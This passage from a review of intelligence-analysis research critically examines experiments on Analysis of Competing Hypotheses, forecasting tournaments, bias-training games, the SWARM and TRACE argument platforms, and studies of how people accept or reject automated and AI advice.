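Working analysts may not need much correction for confirmation bias. Researchers gave 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets pairs of hypotheses with the evidence already rated, and inferred from their choices how they had combined it. About 66% weighed evidence for and against each hypothesis, 19% relied only on supporting evidence, and 15% relied only on contrary evidence, as ACH prescribes. The researchers then changed the credibility of the evidence so that the other hypothesis became the better choice. Almost all of those who weighed both kinds of evidence switched, compared with only a third of those who relied on contrary evidence alone. The latter group had only nine people, so the difference is suggestive at best.

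The layout of the matrix may also matter. In a companion experiment, 161 staff and students at a British university received the same evidence in one of three formats: text, a standard ACH matrix, or a transposed matrix with hypotheses in rows and evidence in columns. Participants with the transposed matrix were less likely to rely only on supporting evidence than those with the other two formats. Participants did not follow the rest of the ACH procedure, so the experiment tested only the layout, but an agency could change that easily.

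### Fifty British analysts and four tribes

Reducing bias is useful mainly if it makes conclusions more accurate. The best test of whether it does is a single experiment at a British intelligence organisation, described in two papers. Mandel and colleagues analyse the probabilities that the analysts gave at the end, and Dhami and colleagues analyse the analysts' written working. Because both papers draw on the same experiment, they cannot count as independent confirmations of each other.

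The researchers randomly assigned 50 analysts on a training course to two groups of 25. Most were fairly new to the job, with an average of 14 months' experience. One group had half a day of ACH training before the task and had to use the technique. The other group received the training afterwards and could use any method, but it was instructed to give the relative likelihood of all the hypotheses, the most diagnostic information and the reasons for rejecting alternatives.

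Each analyst had to judge which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. The tribes, called Acanda, Bango, Conda and Dengo, made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the population. The analysts learned how common twelve features, such as speaking a certain language or being under 40, were in each tribe, and which of these features the man had. A truth serum ruled out lying. If the features are treated as independent, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 8% for Acanda, 15% for Bango, 46% for Conda and 31% for Dengo.

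Dividing each of these answers by the tribe's share of the population shows that the twelve features alone support Acanda about as well as Conda. Conda is much more likely only because there are six times as many Condas as Acandas.

The researchers measured accuracy as the average gap between an analyst's four probabilities and the Bayesian ones. The gap was 0.26 with ACH and 0.21 without, so the ACH group did slightly worse. The difference was not statistically significant, and its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.02 in favour of ACH to 0.11 against. The experiment therefore gives good reason to doubt that ACH substantially improves accuracy on such a task, but it does not establish that ACH reduces accuracy. ACH also did not help analysts rank the tribes correctly.

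ACH did make analysts much better at judging which features were informative. The average correlation between their ratings and a mathematical measure of each feature's usefulness was 0.68 in the ACH group and 0.17 in the control group. However, those who rated the features well were no more accurate than the rest of the ACH group. Mandel and colleagues suggest that attending to one item at a time helped analysts assess the evidence, but that the scoring rule then gave them a poor way to combine it.

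The analysts' written notes partly support this explanation. Some totals in the table are below 25 because not every analyst's notes allowed the comparison.

| What analysts did | ACH group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Listed all twelve items of evidence | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Took account of how diagnostic the evidence was | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Used the base rates | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
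| Checked how sensitive the conclusion was | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Scored the evidence consistently | 1 of 25 | 4 of 9 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

The ACH group was more thorough in several ways that trainers want, but it chose the right tribe about as often as the control group. Both groups did little better than the one in four expected from guessing. Analysts who used ACH were also far less likely to use the base rates, which were almost enough to identify the right tribe in this task.

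Most of the 25 also did not follow the scoring rule. Only five relied solely on contrary evidence, as they had been trained to, while 19 combined evidence for and against. Combining the two was probably sensible, but it means the experiment tested ACH as new analysts practise it rather than as Heuer and his successors described it. In the control group, 14 people drew an ACH-style matrix without being told to. The two groups therefore differed less than their labels imply, which would make any effect of the technique harder to detect.

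### Correcting the answers afterwards

The same experiment tested two statistical corrections that don't require analysts to change how they think. Both start from an error in the analysts' probabilities. The man belonged to exactly one tribe, so each analyst's four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but the average total was 177% in the ACH group and 154% in the control group.

The first repair finds the nearest set of probabilities that adds up to 100%. If an analyst gives the tribes 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, the total is 120%, so the method subtracts five percentage points from each. Across all 50 analysts, this reduced the average error from 0.23 to 0.15 and removed nearly all of the difference between the groups. Dividing each probability by the analyst's total worked slightly better, reducing the average error to 0.13.

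The second repair averages the corrected answers of several analysts. Averaging all 50 reduced the error to 0.09, 61% below the original figure. Most of the improvement came with the first three analysts.

Even with the 61% reduction in error, the average of 50 trained analysts was only about as accurate as copying the four base rates from the briefing, which would have given an error of about 0.095. Ignoring all the information and giving each tribe 25% would have given an error of about 0.135. Mandel and colleagues found that averaging random answers reduced the error by a similar amount, because averaging cancels out extreme values even when the answers reflect no knowledge. The analysts' averages did reflect some knowledge, though, since they came closer to ranking the tribes correctly as the groups grew, while averages of random answers did not.

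Both repairs need numerical probabilities, while analysts usually write words such as "likely". They also work best when the hypotheses are clearly separate and cover every possibility. Still, an agency could check in seconds whether an analyst's probabilities add up to 100%, and this check would catch a fault that ACH did not prevent. Other ways of pooling judgments have been tested in more realistic conditions.

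### Evidence from unreliable sources

The tribes task gave analysts exact and truthful information, which they rarely have at work. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, used more realistic evidence, but recruited 227 Canadian graduates online instead of analysts. In six short cases, participants judged whether a graffiti suspect was a gang member or a street artist. Each case included a background check that described one answer as "likely" or "highly likely", and reports from two informants, graded on NATO's scale. An A1 report is credible information from a completely reliable source, while an F3 report is possibly true information from a source whose reliability nobody can judge.

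The cases had no correct answers, so the researchers tested whether participants' judgments were consistent with their own probability estimates. Before the cases began, participants stated the probability they attached to each phrase and grade. The researchers then applied Bayes' rule to each participant's numbers and compared the result with that participant's judgment.

ACH did not improve any of the measures. Both groups gave the two answers probabilities that added up to more than 100% and were much closer to 50% than the groups' own numbers warranted. The six cases formed three pairs, with the labels swapped in the second case of each pair, so a consistent person would have swapped the probabilities too. Answers departed from this by 0.22 on average with ACH and 0.18 without it, a small difference that just missed statistical significance.

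ACH users also gave weight to worthless evidence. If an informant's claim is as likely to be false as true, it should favour neither hypothesis. In the matrices, such a claim had roughly a third as much influence as one the participant considered certain. In the border case, an analyst might enter a report as evidence against invasion simply because it says the army is bluffing, even though the source's reliability is unknown.

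In a related experiment by Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, participants judged three hypotheses before and after using ACH. Karvetski and Mandel report that the judgments made after ACH were less coherent and that ACH users were no more accurate than a control group. Averaging several people's judgments also worked better with those made before ACH. Two pieces of evidence in the task always occurred together, so the second added no information, but ACH users tended to count both in full. Pointing out the overlap made them more likely to do so. A paper technique can therefore encourage this error, known as correlation neglect, just as an AI aid can.

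### Overcorrection and noise

Chang, Berdini, Mandel and Tetlock (2018) gave a general explanation for why structured techniques might work less well than expected. They argued that most biases have an opposite, and that a technique that counters one may push analysts into the other. Someone trained to distrust supporting evidence may dismiss it when it is sound, and someone trained to doubt confident judgments may become underconfident. The second risk is real, because Mandel and colleagues cite work in which intelligence analysts' strategic forecasts were already underconfident, and making those forecasts more extreme improved their calibration.

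The critics also charge that agencies neglect noise, or random inconsistency between analysts and within one analyst's work. Having everyone follow the same written steps may not reduce noise, because each step calls for a judgment and vague instructions let people make it differently. Users of ACH, for instance, must rate "consistency" without a definition. One analyst may ask how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, another how likely the hypothesis is given the evidence, and a third whether the two seem to go together.

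The experiments give more support to the charge that ACH makes judgments noisier than to the charge that it makes analysts overcorrect. ACH users scored evidence inconsistently in the British experiment, often reached conclusions that did not follow from their own matrices, and made slightly less stable judgments in the graffiti cases. There is little sign that ACH made people too hostile to supporting evidence, perhaps because most of the British analysts ignored the instruction to disregard such evidence. Karvetski and Mandel suggest that the technique could harm the best analysts most, by drawing their attention from the problem to the procedure, while helping the weakest, but no experiment has yet tested this.

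### What defenders say

In a 2009 lecture to the US National Academies, Heuer argued that accuracy, the measure most of these experiments used, was a poor test of ACH and that the quality of the analysis was a better one. The argument has some force, since a sound assessment can turn out wrong. But the tribes task avoids that problem because the researchers compared analysts' judgments with the probabilities that the evidence supported, not with a single outcome. If better analysis does not bring judgments closer to those probabilities, it is unclear how a minister would benefit from it.

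Defenders also value the matrix as a record. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* recommends the technique for controversial issues, where analysts want to leave an audit trail of what they considered and how they reached their judgment. Nine of the 25 British analysts who used ACH reached a conclusion that did not match their revised matrix, so the trail can mislead anyone who assumes the conclusion came from it. But a reviewer who compares the two can see the mismatch and ask about it, which would be much harder if the analyst had written nothing down. This case for ACH does not depend on the scoring rule being right, but it is mostly untested, because none of the experiments had reviewers use matrices to find errors.

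There is also little evidence that ACH helps teams. Heuer thought a shared matrix would show colleagues exactly where they disagreed and make the disagreement less personal, but Dhami and colleagues found little support for this. The nine student groups with shared software remained biased. In nearly all the experiments, however, people worked alone, even though Heuer's first step calls for colleagues with different views.

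The most common objection is that the tasks were short and artificial. Mandel and colleagues accept that theirs lacked realism, but see no reason why a technique that fails on a tidy problem should succeed on a messy one. Their argument is persuasive for the scoring rule, which does not improve when the evidence is worse, but less persuasive for the rest of ACH. The tribes task supplied all four hypotheses and all twelve items of evidence, so it could not show whether ACH helps analysts think of explanations they would otherwise have missed. The task also excluded deception, and twelve items may be too few to show the benefit of writing everything down.

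The notes on Hypothesis also suggest that analysts may show little confirmation bias in experiments because Heuer's ideas have spread through the profession since the 1990s. If so, an untrained control group has already had some of the treatment. That could explain why so many of the British controls drew a matrix, but it would not explain the law students' results. It would also give an agency no reason to keep paying for formal training in the full procedure.

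### Adoption ahead of testing

Agencies adopted ACH well before most of these experiments. The US Congress called for alternative analysis in its 2004 intelligence reform, and structured techniques became a standard part of training. A 2009 US government handbook stated that ACH had proved highly effective with large amounts of data, but Mandel and colleagues point out that it cited no evidence.

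In 2016 the research organisation RAND examined structured analytic techniques more broadly in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* and found that agencies had promoted them with little effort to assess whether they worked. RAND also tried out a way of assessing them by reading a sample of finished papers from the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Intelligence Council. Papers that used structured techniques generally covered a broader range of outcomes and implications. This breadth is useful, and analysts are expected to provide it under Directive 203. But RAND's comparison could not show that the techniques caused it, since analysts may choose them for questions that already have many possible outcomes. The comparison also did not show that the broader papers were more accurate.

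A 2017 review called the support for ACH highly credible. David Mandel, a Canadian government defence scientist, and his colleagues reject that judgment because the early studies were small and rarely measured accuracy. A later review, quoted in the notes on Hypothesis, concluded that no study had demonstrated an overall positive effect on intelligence analysis. This conclusion fits the experiments, but Mandel co-wrote that review, the critique with Chang and several of the main tests. The studies by Cheikes, Whitesmith and Maegherman, which he did not co-write, also found little or no benefit, though they measured bias more than accuracy.

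As of 2026, no agency appears to have published a larger trial of ACH with working analysts. A trial would need about 85 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one in the tribes experiment. That experiment's researchers had to stop at 25 per group because the organisation changed its training programme.

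## Experiments on training, pooling and argument software

The largest experiments on the kind of judgment analysts make tested methods other than ACH. Much of the money came from the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. It paid for forecasting tournaments, video games that teach people about biases, and websites where groups reason through a problem together. The tournaments measured accuracy against real events, but most of the participants were volunteers from outside the agencies. The main test of a reasoning website used working analysts and measured how well they argued rather than how accurate they were.

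### The forecasting tournaments

From 2011 to 2015, university teams competed to give the most accurate probabilities for events that US agencies considered relevant to national security, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, also ran experiments that randomly assigned its volunteers to different conditions. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years. The project recruited volunteers through professional societies, alumni associations and science blogs, and required them to have a university degree. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and forecasters could change their answers at any time.

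The tournament used the original Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps for every possible answer and runs from 0 to 2. On a yes-or-no question it is twice the score defined earlier, so a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.5. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), an article on the tournament, points out that this rule gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe. Someone who thinks an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.42 by reporting 70% and a worse score, 0.50, by reporting 90%.

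In the first year, some volunteers took about 45 minutes of probability training. It taught them to start from a comparison class (a set of similar past cases), average estimates from several sources, and watch for overconfidence. In the border case, the analyst would begin by asking how many earlier build-ups had ended in an attack, a step that ACH does not include. Other volunteers took scenario training, which taught them to imagine more possible futures and question their assumptions, much as the agencies' own courses already did.

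In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) followed the probability training through all four years. They included only people who worked alone and attempted more than 30 questions in a year.

| Tournament year | Brier score without training | Brier score with training | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
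| 4 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

The gain is small on any one question. A forecaster who always gave the correct answer a 56% probability would score about 0.39, and one who gave it 59% would score about 0.34. But the training never took more than an hour, and its effect lasted through a forecasting season of eight or nine months. Scenario training worked about as well as probability training in this sample. Mellers and colleagues, who had more forecasters, found it somewhat less effective than probability training but better than no training. Agencies therefore have some reason to think that part of what they already teach is useful.

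Chang and colleagues also tried to find out which lessons mattered. In the fourth year, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which principles they had used to explain a forecast. Those who cited comparison classes had better scores. Citing the politics of a question, such as the preferences of powerful people, was not linked to better scores. These are only correlations, and forecasters may have cited comparison classes mostly on questions that past cases made easier.

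All the volunteers, trained and untrained, could see their own score and rank, so comparing the two groups does not show what effect feedback had. Seeing their scores apparently taught people little unless they also had some idea of what to do differently. In the second year, untrained forecasters who had already been scored for a year averaged 0.39, the same as untrained newcomers, while returning forecasters with training averaged 0.34.

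### Teams and superforecasters

The project also randomly assigned some volunteers to teams of up to 15 (25 in the first year), whose members shared news and criticised each other's reasoning on a website. Members still entered their own probabilities, and the website did not systematically show them their teammates' probabilities. The table gives average Brier scores in the second year at three points while a question was open.

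| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Working alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In teams, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In teams, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Medical Xpress (2015) put the teams' overall advantage at about 10%, but the gap was much wider by the last week. Members of teams that commented more tended to forecast better, although this may be simply because keen forecasters comment more.

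The superforecasters were the 60 best performers of the first year, whom the project placed in five elite teams. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers, 2015) reports that for two years in a row their scores did not slip back towards the average, as would be expected if luck had put them at the top. Forecasting skill therefore seems to be real and fairly stable. It is less clear how much the elite teams added, because the project had no comparison group of top performers who kept working alone.

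Popular Science's *How a US intelligence program created a team of 'Superforecasters'* describes superforecasters as consistently better than experts such as intelligence analysts. The evidence for that is much weaker than the evidence on training and teams. The usual comparison is with US analysts who forecast events in an internal prediction market, and outsiders don't know how many of them were working on their own subjects or how seriously they took the forecasting.

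### Why averaging helps and when it stops helping

The Good Judgment Project combined its volunteers' forecasts before submitting them. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) credits the project's aggregation algorithms with part of its lead over a simple average of the crowd. The Brier scores in the two tables are averages of individual scores, so they don't include this gain.

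Suppose the evidence in the border case supports a 30% chance of attack, and five analysts working separately estimate 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%. Their average is 30% because the high and low errors cancel. Now suppose all five have read a planted report that adds 20 points to each estimate. Their average is 50%, and adding a sixth analyst who has read the same report will not bring it down.

Real groups usually fall between these cases. Let σ² be the average squared error of one person's estimate, measured from the probability the evidence supports, and let ρ be the correlation between any two people's errors. If people are about equally accurate and err upwards as often as downwards over many questions, the average of *n* estimates has this squared error:

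Error of the average = σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

If errors are independent (ρ = 0), averaging ten people's estimates reduces the squared error to 10% of one person's. With a correlation of 0.5, averaging ten estimates reduces it only to 55%, and adding more people can never bring it below 50%. Averaging still does no harm, since the squared error of an average is never larger than the average of the members' squared errors. But treating the group's agreement as extra evidence can mislead a reader.

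An algorithm can improve on a plain average by giving more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records. It can also move the average away from 50%, on the reasoning that people who hold different evidence would be more confident if they could combine it. That reasoning fails when everyone has the same evidence, so an agency whose analysts all read the same cables should make a smaller adjustment than a tournament whose volunteers use different sources. Weighting by past accuracy also requires scored forecasts, which few agencies seem to keep. A plain average doesn't require them, and in the 2018 experiment with British analysts, most of its benefit came from averaging just three people's judgments.

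Discussion complicates this, because people who talk to each other may start to make the same mistakes. Mellers and colleagues describe a trade-off in which independent forecasters' errors should balance out, but the forecasters cannot share what they know. They found that team members were individually more accurate, but their results do not show whether the average of ten team members beats the average of ten people working alone, which is closer to the choice an agency faces. An agency could record estimates before and after a discussion and compare them.

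The tournament's methods also require questions that can be scored on a set closing date, such as "Will the army cross the border within sixty days?" A question like "Is the president bluffing?" would not have qualified.

Agencies used the forecasts more readily than they adopted the methods behind them. In 2015 the University of Pennsylvania group was still supplying forecasts to the US intelligence community, which scored them. Barbara Mellers, one of the group's leaders, argued for using tournaments regularly to track analysts' performance. ODNI's own checks still do not score forecasts.

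### Games that teach people about bias

IARPA's Sirius programme tested whether a single training session could lessen biases that lectures had mostly failed to reduce. In one of its games, *Missing: The Pursuit of Terry Hughes*, the player searches for a missing neighbour, makes judgments along the way, then gets personal feedback on the biases in them. In *Debiasing Decisions*, Carey Morewedge and colleagues compared games like this with instructional videos in experiments covering six biases, including confirmation bias and anchoring.

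Immediately after training, the games had reduced bias scores by at least 32% and the videos by at least 19%. At least two months later, the reductions were still at least 24% for the games and 19% for the videos. Bias also fell on kinds of problem that the training had not covered. But the participants were volunteers, not working analysts, and the outcome was their score on tests of bias. A better score on such a test does not necessarily mean better judgment on intelligence questions, such as whether an army will attack.

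The best evidence that the training carries over to other tasks comes from about 300 graduate business students. They played the game either before or after working on a case in which a racing team must decide whether to compete despite a risk of engine failure. The case makes it easy to look only at evidence in favour of racing. Students who had played the game first were 29% less likely to choose to race, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Debiasing Your Decisions*. They also wrote fewer arguments that merely confirmed that choice. The effect was as strong after 43 days or more as after 11 days.

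This decision has a defensible right answer, so it comes closer to measuring accuracy than a bias questionnaire does, but it is still one case with one tempting mistake. *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, a systematic review, found only 12 articles that met its standards, although it required a delay of only two weeks after training. Those articles contained 15 experiments on whether training lasted and three on whether it also carried over to other situations. The review recommends studies of at least a year.

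No agency appears to have published a test of how the Sirius games affect its own analysts' assessments. Such a test would also need to check for overcorrection.

### SWARM and TRACE

The CREATE programme, which began in 2017, tried to improve the whole written argument. IARPA funded four teams to build online platforms that combined crowdsourcing with structured techniques. After the first phase, it kept only one platform, SWARM, from the University of Melbourne's Hunt Lab.

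SWARM's technique is "Contending Analyses". Team members work under animal pseudonyms such as quokka46, so that a junior analyst can criticise a senior one without fear of consequences. Several members write their own answers to the problem. The others comment on these drafts, add sources and score each draft from 0 to 100. The draft with the highest average score becomes the basis of the team's report, which members then edit together. The Hunt Lab's *The SWARM Platform* explains that only a core group needs to write full analyses, and others can contribute by reviewing or finding material.

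The main test, *Improving analytic reasoning via crowdsourcing and structured analytic techniques* (2020), compared reports that professional analysts wrote on the SWARM platform with reports they wrote using their organisations' normal methods. The SWARM reports scored 1.37 standard deviations higher for quality of reasoning. If scores follow a bell curve, the average SWARM report would score higher than about 91% of the ordinary ones. This is a very large effect for this field, and unlike most results on structured techniques, it comes from working analysts. However, the platform's developers ran the study, and it tested the platform as a whole, so the gain could have come from the technique, the anonymity, or having more people work on each report.

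It also depends on the raters. In a separate trial, fifteen people with experience of marking essays rated 64 reports from the project, using criteria based on Directive 203. Agreement between single raters was poor, at 0.37 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but it rose to 0.61 for averages of three raters. Averaging therefore helps with ratings as it does with forecasts, but it cannot remove a preference that raters share, for example for longer or more polished reports. Van Gelder, who led the SWARM project, points out that nobody has an independent gold standard of report quality against which to validate ODNI's scale.

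In *Validating a forced-choice method for eliciting quality-of-reasoning judgments*, Marcoci, Webb and colleagues (2023) collected 279 arguments that SWARM teams had written about problems with known answers, including logic puzzles, probability questions and working out where a photograph was taken. Raters saw two arguments about the same problem and chose the better-reasoned one. When one argument supported a more accurate answer, online workers picked it 62% of the time and people who had taught or researched reasoning picked it 74% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

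Ratings of reasoning are therefore only loosely related to accuracy. Even the experts preferred the argument for the less accurate answer about a quarter of the time. The relationship may be looser still in intelligence work. Most of these problems came with all the information needed to solve them, so raters may have worked out the answer and favoured the argument that reached it. A manager reading a paper on the president's intentions doesn't have the information to do that.

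TRACE, a CREATE platform from a team led by Syracuse University, offered people a set of tools to use in any order. In an online experiment, its users' reasoning was rated higher than that of people who worked unaided or used a conventional technique with a fixed sequence of steps. The participants were American graduates recruited through a crowdsourcing site, and the researchers again scored reasoning rather than accuracy. The result fits the suspicion that ACH's fixed procedure distracts people from the problem, though the difference between the two tools could have other causes.

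CREATE ended in February 2020 without its planned third phase. Two months later, about 100 researchers from Australian universities used SWARM to write a report for the health minister on relaxing COVID-19 restrictions. IARPA cites this as evidence of the programme's value. Intelligence agencies made less use of the platform. In *Intelligence analysis in multidisciplinary teams*, Wright (2020) reports trying it with Australian government teams and concludes that technical and cultural obstacles hindered everyday use. Wright thought it had more immediate promise as a training tool.

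### What the better methods had in common

In his dissertation, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, Stephen Coulthart assessed twelve core structured techniques by sampling from more than 2,000 studies. He found moderate to strong evidence for three: ACH, brainstorming and devil's advocacy, in which someone argues against the prevailing view. His favourable verdict on ACH is hard to reconcile with the later experiments and with his own finding that weighing evidence matters more than looking for evidence against a hypothesis, which ACH requires.

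Coulthart's other findings have held up better. He found that face-to-face collaboration made groups less creative and that conflict tended to improve analysis. An experiment with 21 graduate students of intelligence supported the findings on creativity and weighing evidence. He also surveyed 80 working analysts at one US agency, and a third said they never used structured techniques. Analysts with training used them more, but time pressure made no detectable difference.

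In most of the methods with the best results, people produced their own answers before the group settled on one. Tournament forecasters entered their own probabilities, and SWARM's members wrote competing drafts. Both systems then used simple arithmetic to combine the forecasts or the ratings of drafts, instead of relying on whoever argued most forcefully. With ACH, an analyst has to combine a dozen judgments into one conclusion by hand, and many of the British analysts went wrong at that step.

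Feedback was also common. Forecasters learned what had happened in the world, players of the Sirius games learned which of their answers were biased, and SWARM's writers learned what colleagues thought of their drafts. An analyst can learn that a well-argued judgment was wrong only from the first kind. The games worked better than the videos, which suggests that personal feedback and practice help. But no experiment here tested the same training with and without outcome scores, or compared independent drafts with shared ones while keeping the rest of the method the same. An agency would have good reason to copy the combination, but it would not yet know which parts it could leave out.

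## Experiments on accepting and rejecting automated advice

An analyst who uses a classifier must decide whether to accept a machine's answer, which often comes without reasons. Forecasters in the tournament teams and writers on SWARM got their second opinions from people, whom they could ask for reasons. Since the 1990s, psychologists have studied how people decide whether to accept automated advice, first in simulated cockpits and more recently with a military identification task. Few if any of the participants were intelligence analysts.

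### A cockpit aid that sometimes failed

The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured errors of omission and commission separately. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students who each flew eight simulated flights. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, and pressed buttons whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers warned them that the aid could fail, but said the gauges and the map were always right.

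The aid handled 12 of 100 events incorrectly, failing to announce six and giving a wrong instruction on the other six. Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Those with the aid also followed 65% of the wrong instructions, although the gauges or the map contradicted every one.

Students with the aid responded correctly to an average of 88.7 of the 100 events, and students without it to 83.7. The abstract of the journal version, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), *Does automation bias decision-making?*, states that unaided participants outperformed aided ones, but that is true only of the 12 events on which the aid failed. The aid increased correct responses by about 11 on the 88 events it handled properly and reduced them by about six on the 12 failures. If people had kept behaving the same way, an aid that failed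 on more than about a fifth of events would have lowered overall accuracy. So a tool can raise an analyst's average accuracy and still make her much more likely to miss a particular field hospital that the tool fails to flag.

The students thought the aid was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so overrating the aid does not explain why they followed it. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds.

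Professional pilots made similar mistakes in a more realistic simulator. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), nearly all of them shut down an engine after a false fire warning, although they could have checked five other indicators to find out whether there was a fire. In a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. People's descriptions of how they use an aid may therefore be a poor guide to their behavior.

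### Friend or foe in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested national-security advice on about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to judge whether it belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds in which they saw a partly hidden aircraft for 7 or 10 seconds. In most of these rounds, an adviser then recommended an answer, and participants could keep their own or switch.

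The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and whether they described it as extensively tested or still being tested. They also randomly made the advice right or wrong, so the adviser was right about half the time, no better than guessing on a question with two possible answers. The "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate than the one still being tested, though participants had no way to know this.

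Participants switched in 23% of the rounds with advice. They switched slightly more often when the adviser was supposedly well tested, and less often if they had done well in practice. Among people with perfect practice scores, 18% switched after AI advice, compared with over 25% of those who got every practice round wrong.

The best-known result concerns experience with AI, which Horowitz and Kahn measured with a single index of knowledge, familiarity and use. They expected people with no background to distrust AI, people with a little to trust it too much, and people with a lot to judge it better. In their statistical model, the chance of switching after AI advice was 20% at the bottom of the index, rose to 25%, and fell to 16% at the top.

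The fall in switching at the highest index scores is less certain than these figures suggest. The published coefficients give 16% only for a score of 1, which nobody in the sample reached. For the highest score in the sample, 0.86, they give about 19%, almost the same as for people with no background. Few participants scored near that level, and three-quarters scored below about 0.31. The data support a rise in switching followed by a decline, but they do not show that experts rely on AI less than complete beginners.

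Switching also differs from automation bias, because a participant who corrected a mistake on good advice counted as a switcher, just like one who abandoned a right answer on bad advice. In the appendix, Horowitz and Kahn looked at the switches that changed whether an answer was correct. Among participants with poor practice scores, about 50% of these switches were improvements for people with little AI background and nearly 70% for people with the most. This suggests that people with more AI background were better at telling good advice from bad, although the researchers did not assign that background, so other differences between people could explain the result.

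### West Point cadets and the public

In May 2025 the researchers gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or younger from the earlier survey who had attended university. It tests for automation bias only in the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer.

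Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of these trials, and members of the public in 9.0%. Both figures are low partly because about half the trials contained correct advice, which made this error impossible. When Kahn and colleagues counted only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age, sex and practice scores, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

These rates probably understate the gap, because in some trials with wrong advice the participant had already chosen the same wrong answer and could not switch to it. Cadets got 77% of their practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the public. If both groups' first answers were about that accurate in the easier rounds, wrong advice led cadets to abandon a right answer about 10% of the time and members of the public about 35% of the time. The public's figure is especially rough, because it would be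 lower if they did better in the real rounds than in practice.

Cadets also switched more often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% of cases) than when they described it as still being tested (4.6%). The public's rates were almost identical under the two descriptions, at 11.7% and 11.4%. The paper's summary tables give overall switching rates about twice as high as these, so the contrast between the groups is more reliable than the exact percentages.

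Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Testing is a good reason to trust a tool in real life, but in this experiment the description was uninformative, and the cadets gained nothing by relying on it more than the public did. An agency whose analysts behave like the cadets would need accurate descriptions of its tools, since a supplier's exaggerated claims about testing could mislead the analysts.

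### Why the cadets did better

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI may explain the difference, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point, since the academy selects its students and those students choose a military career. Only 45% of the invited cadets completed the survey, for which they received a very small amount of course credit.

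The difference in practice scores suggests a simpler explanation for the gap between the groups. Members of the public scored 52% on a two-way choice, which is close to guessing, so many of them may not have understood the task or tried very hard. People who are guessing have little reason to stick with their answers. Adjusting for practice scores did not remove the gap, but five practice rounds measure ability or effort only crudely.

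AI knowledge does not seem to explain the gap either. Cadets scored much higher than the public on the index of AI background (0.41 against 0.25). But in trials with wrong advice, neither that index nor trust in AI had a detectable effect once the researchers controlled for which group a person belonged to. The analysis covered only 870 trials and did not test for a curved relationship like the one in the earlier survey, so it could have missed an effect. Even so, it gives an agency little reason to expect that a general course on AI would make analysts behave like cadets.

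The two groups are also harder to compare because the public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had made AI's mistakes familiar to many people. The words "AI algorithm" may have meant something different to participants by then, although Kahn and colleagues argue that the timing matters little because identifying an aircraft requires no technical knowledge. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while the public leaned clearly towards agreeing. The three-year gap could explain some of the cadets' greater scepticism.

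### What the figure for algorithm aversion counts

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets showed algorithm aversion in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%. They conclude that both groups were much more likely to discount correct advice than to accept incorrect advice. The counts do not support this conclusion, because they appear to include people who already agreed with the correct advice.

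The paper describes its analysis as covering trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, so 236 cadets should have produced about 524 easier trials with AI advice. The same calculation gives 1,560 for the public. Because the advice was right or wrong at random, it should have contradicted the first answer in only half of these trials, or about 262 for the cadets and 780 for the public. The paper instead reports 516 and 1,592, which are close to the expected totals for all easier trials with AI advice, including those in which the participant and the AI agreed.

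The researchers counted a trial as aversion if the advice was correct and the participant did not change their answer. A cadet who correctly identified an enemy aircraft and kept that answer after the AI gave the same one would therefore count as averse to algorithms.

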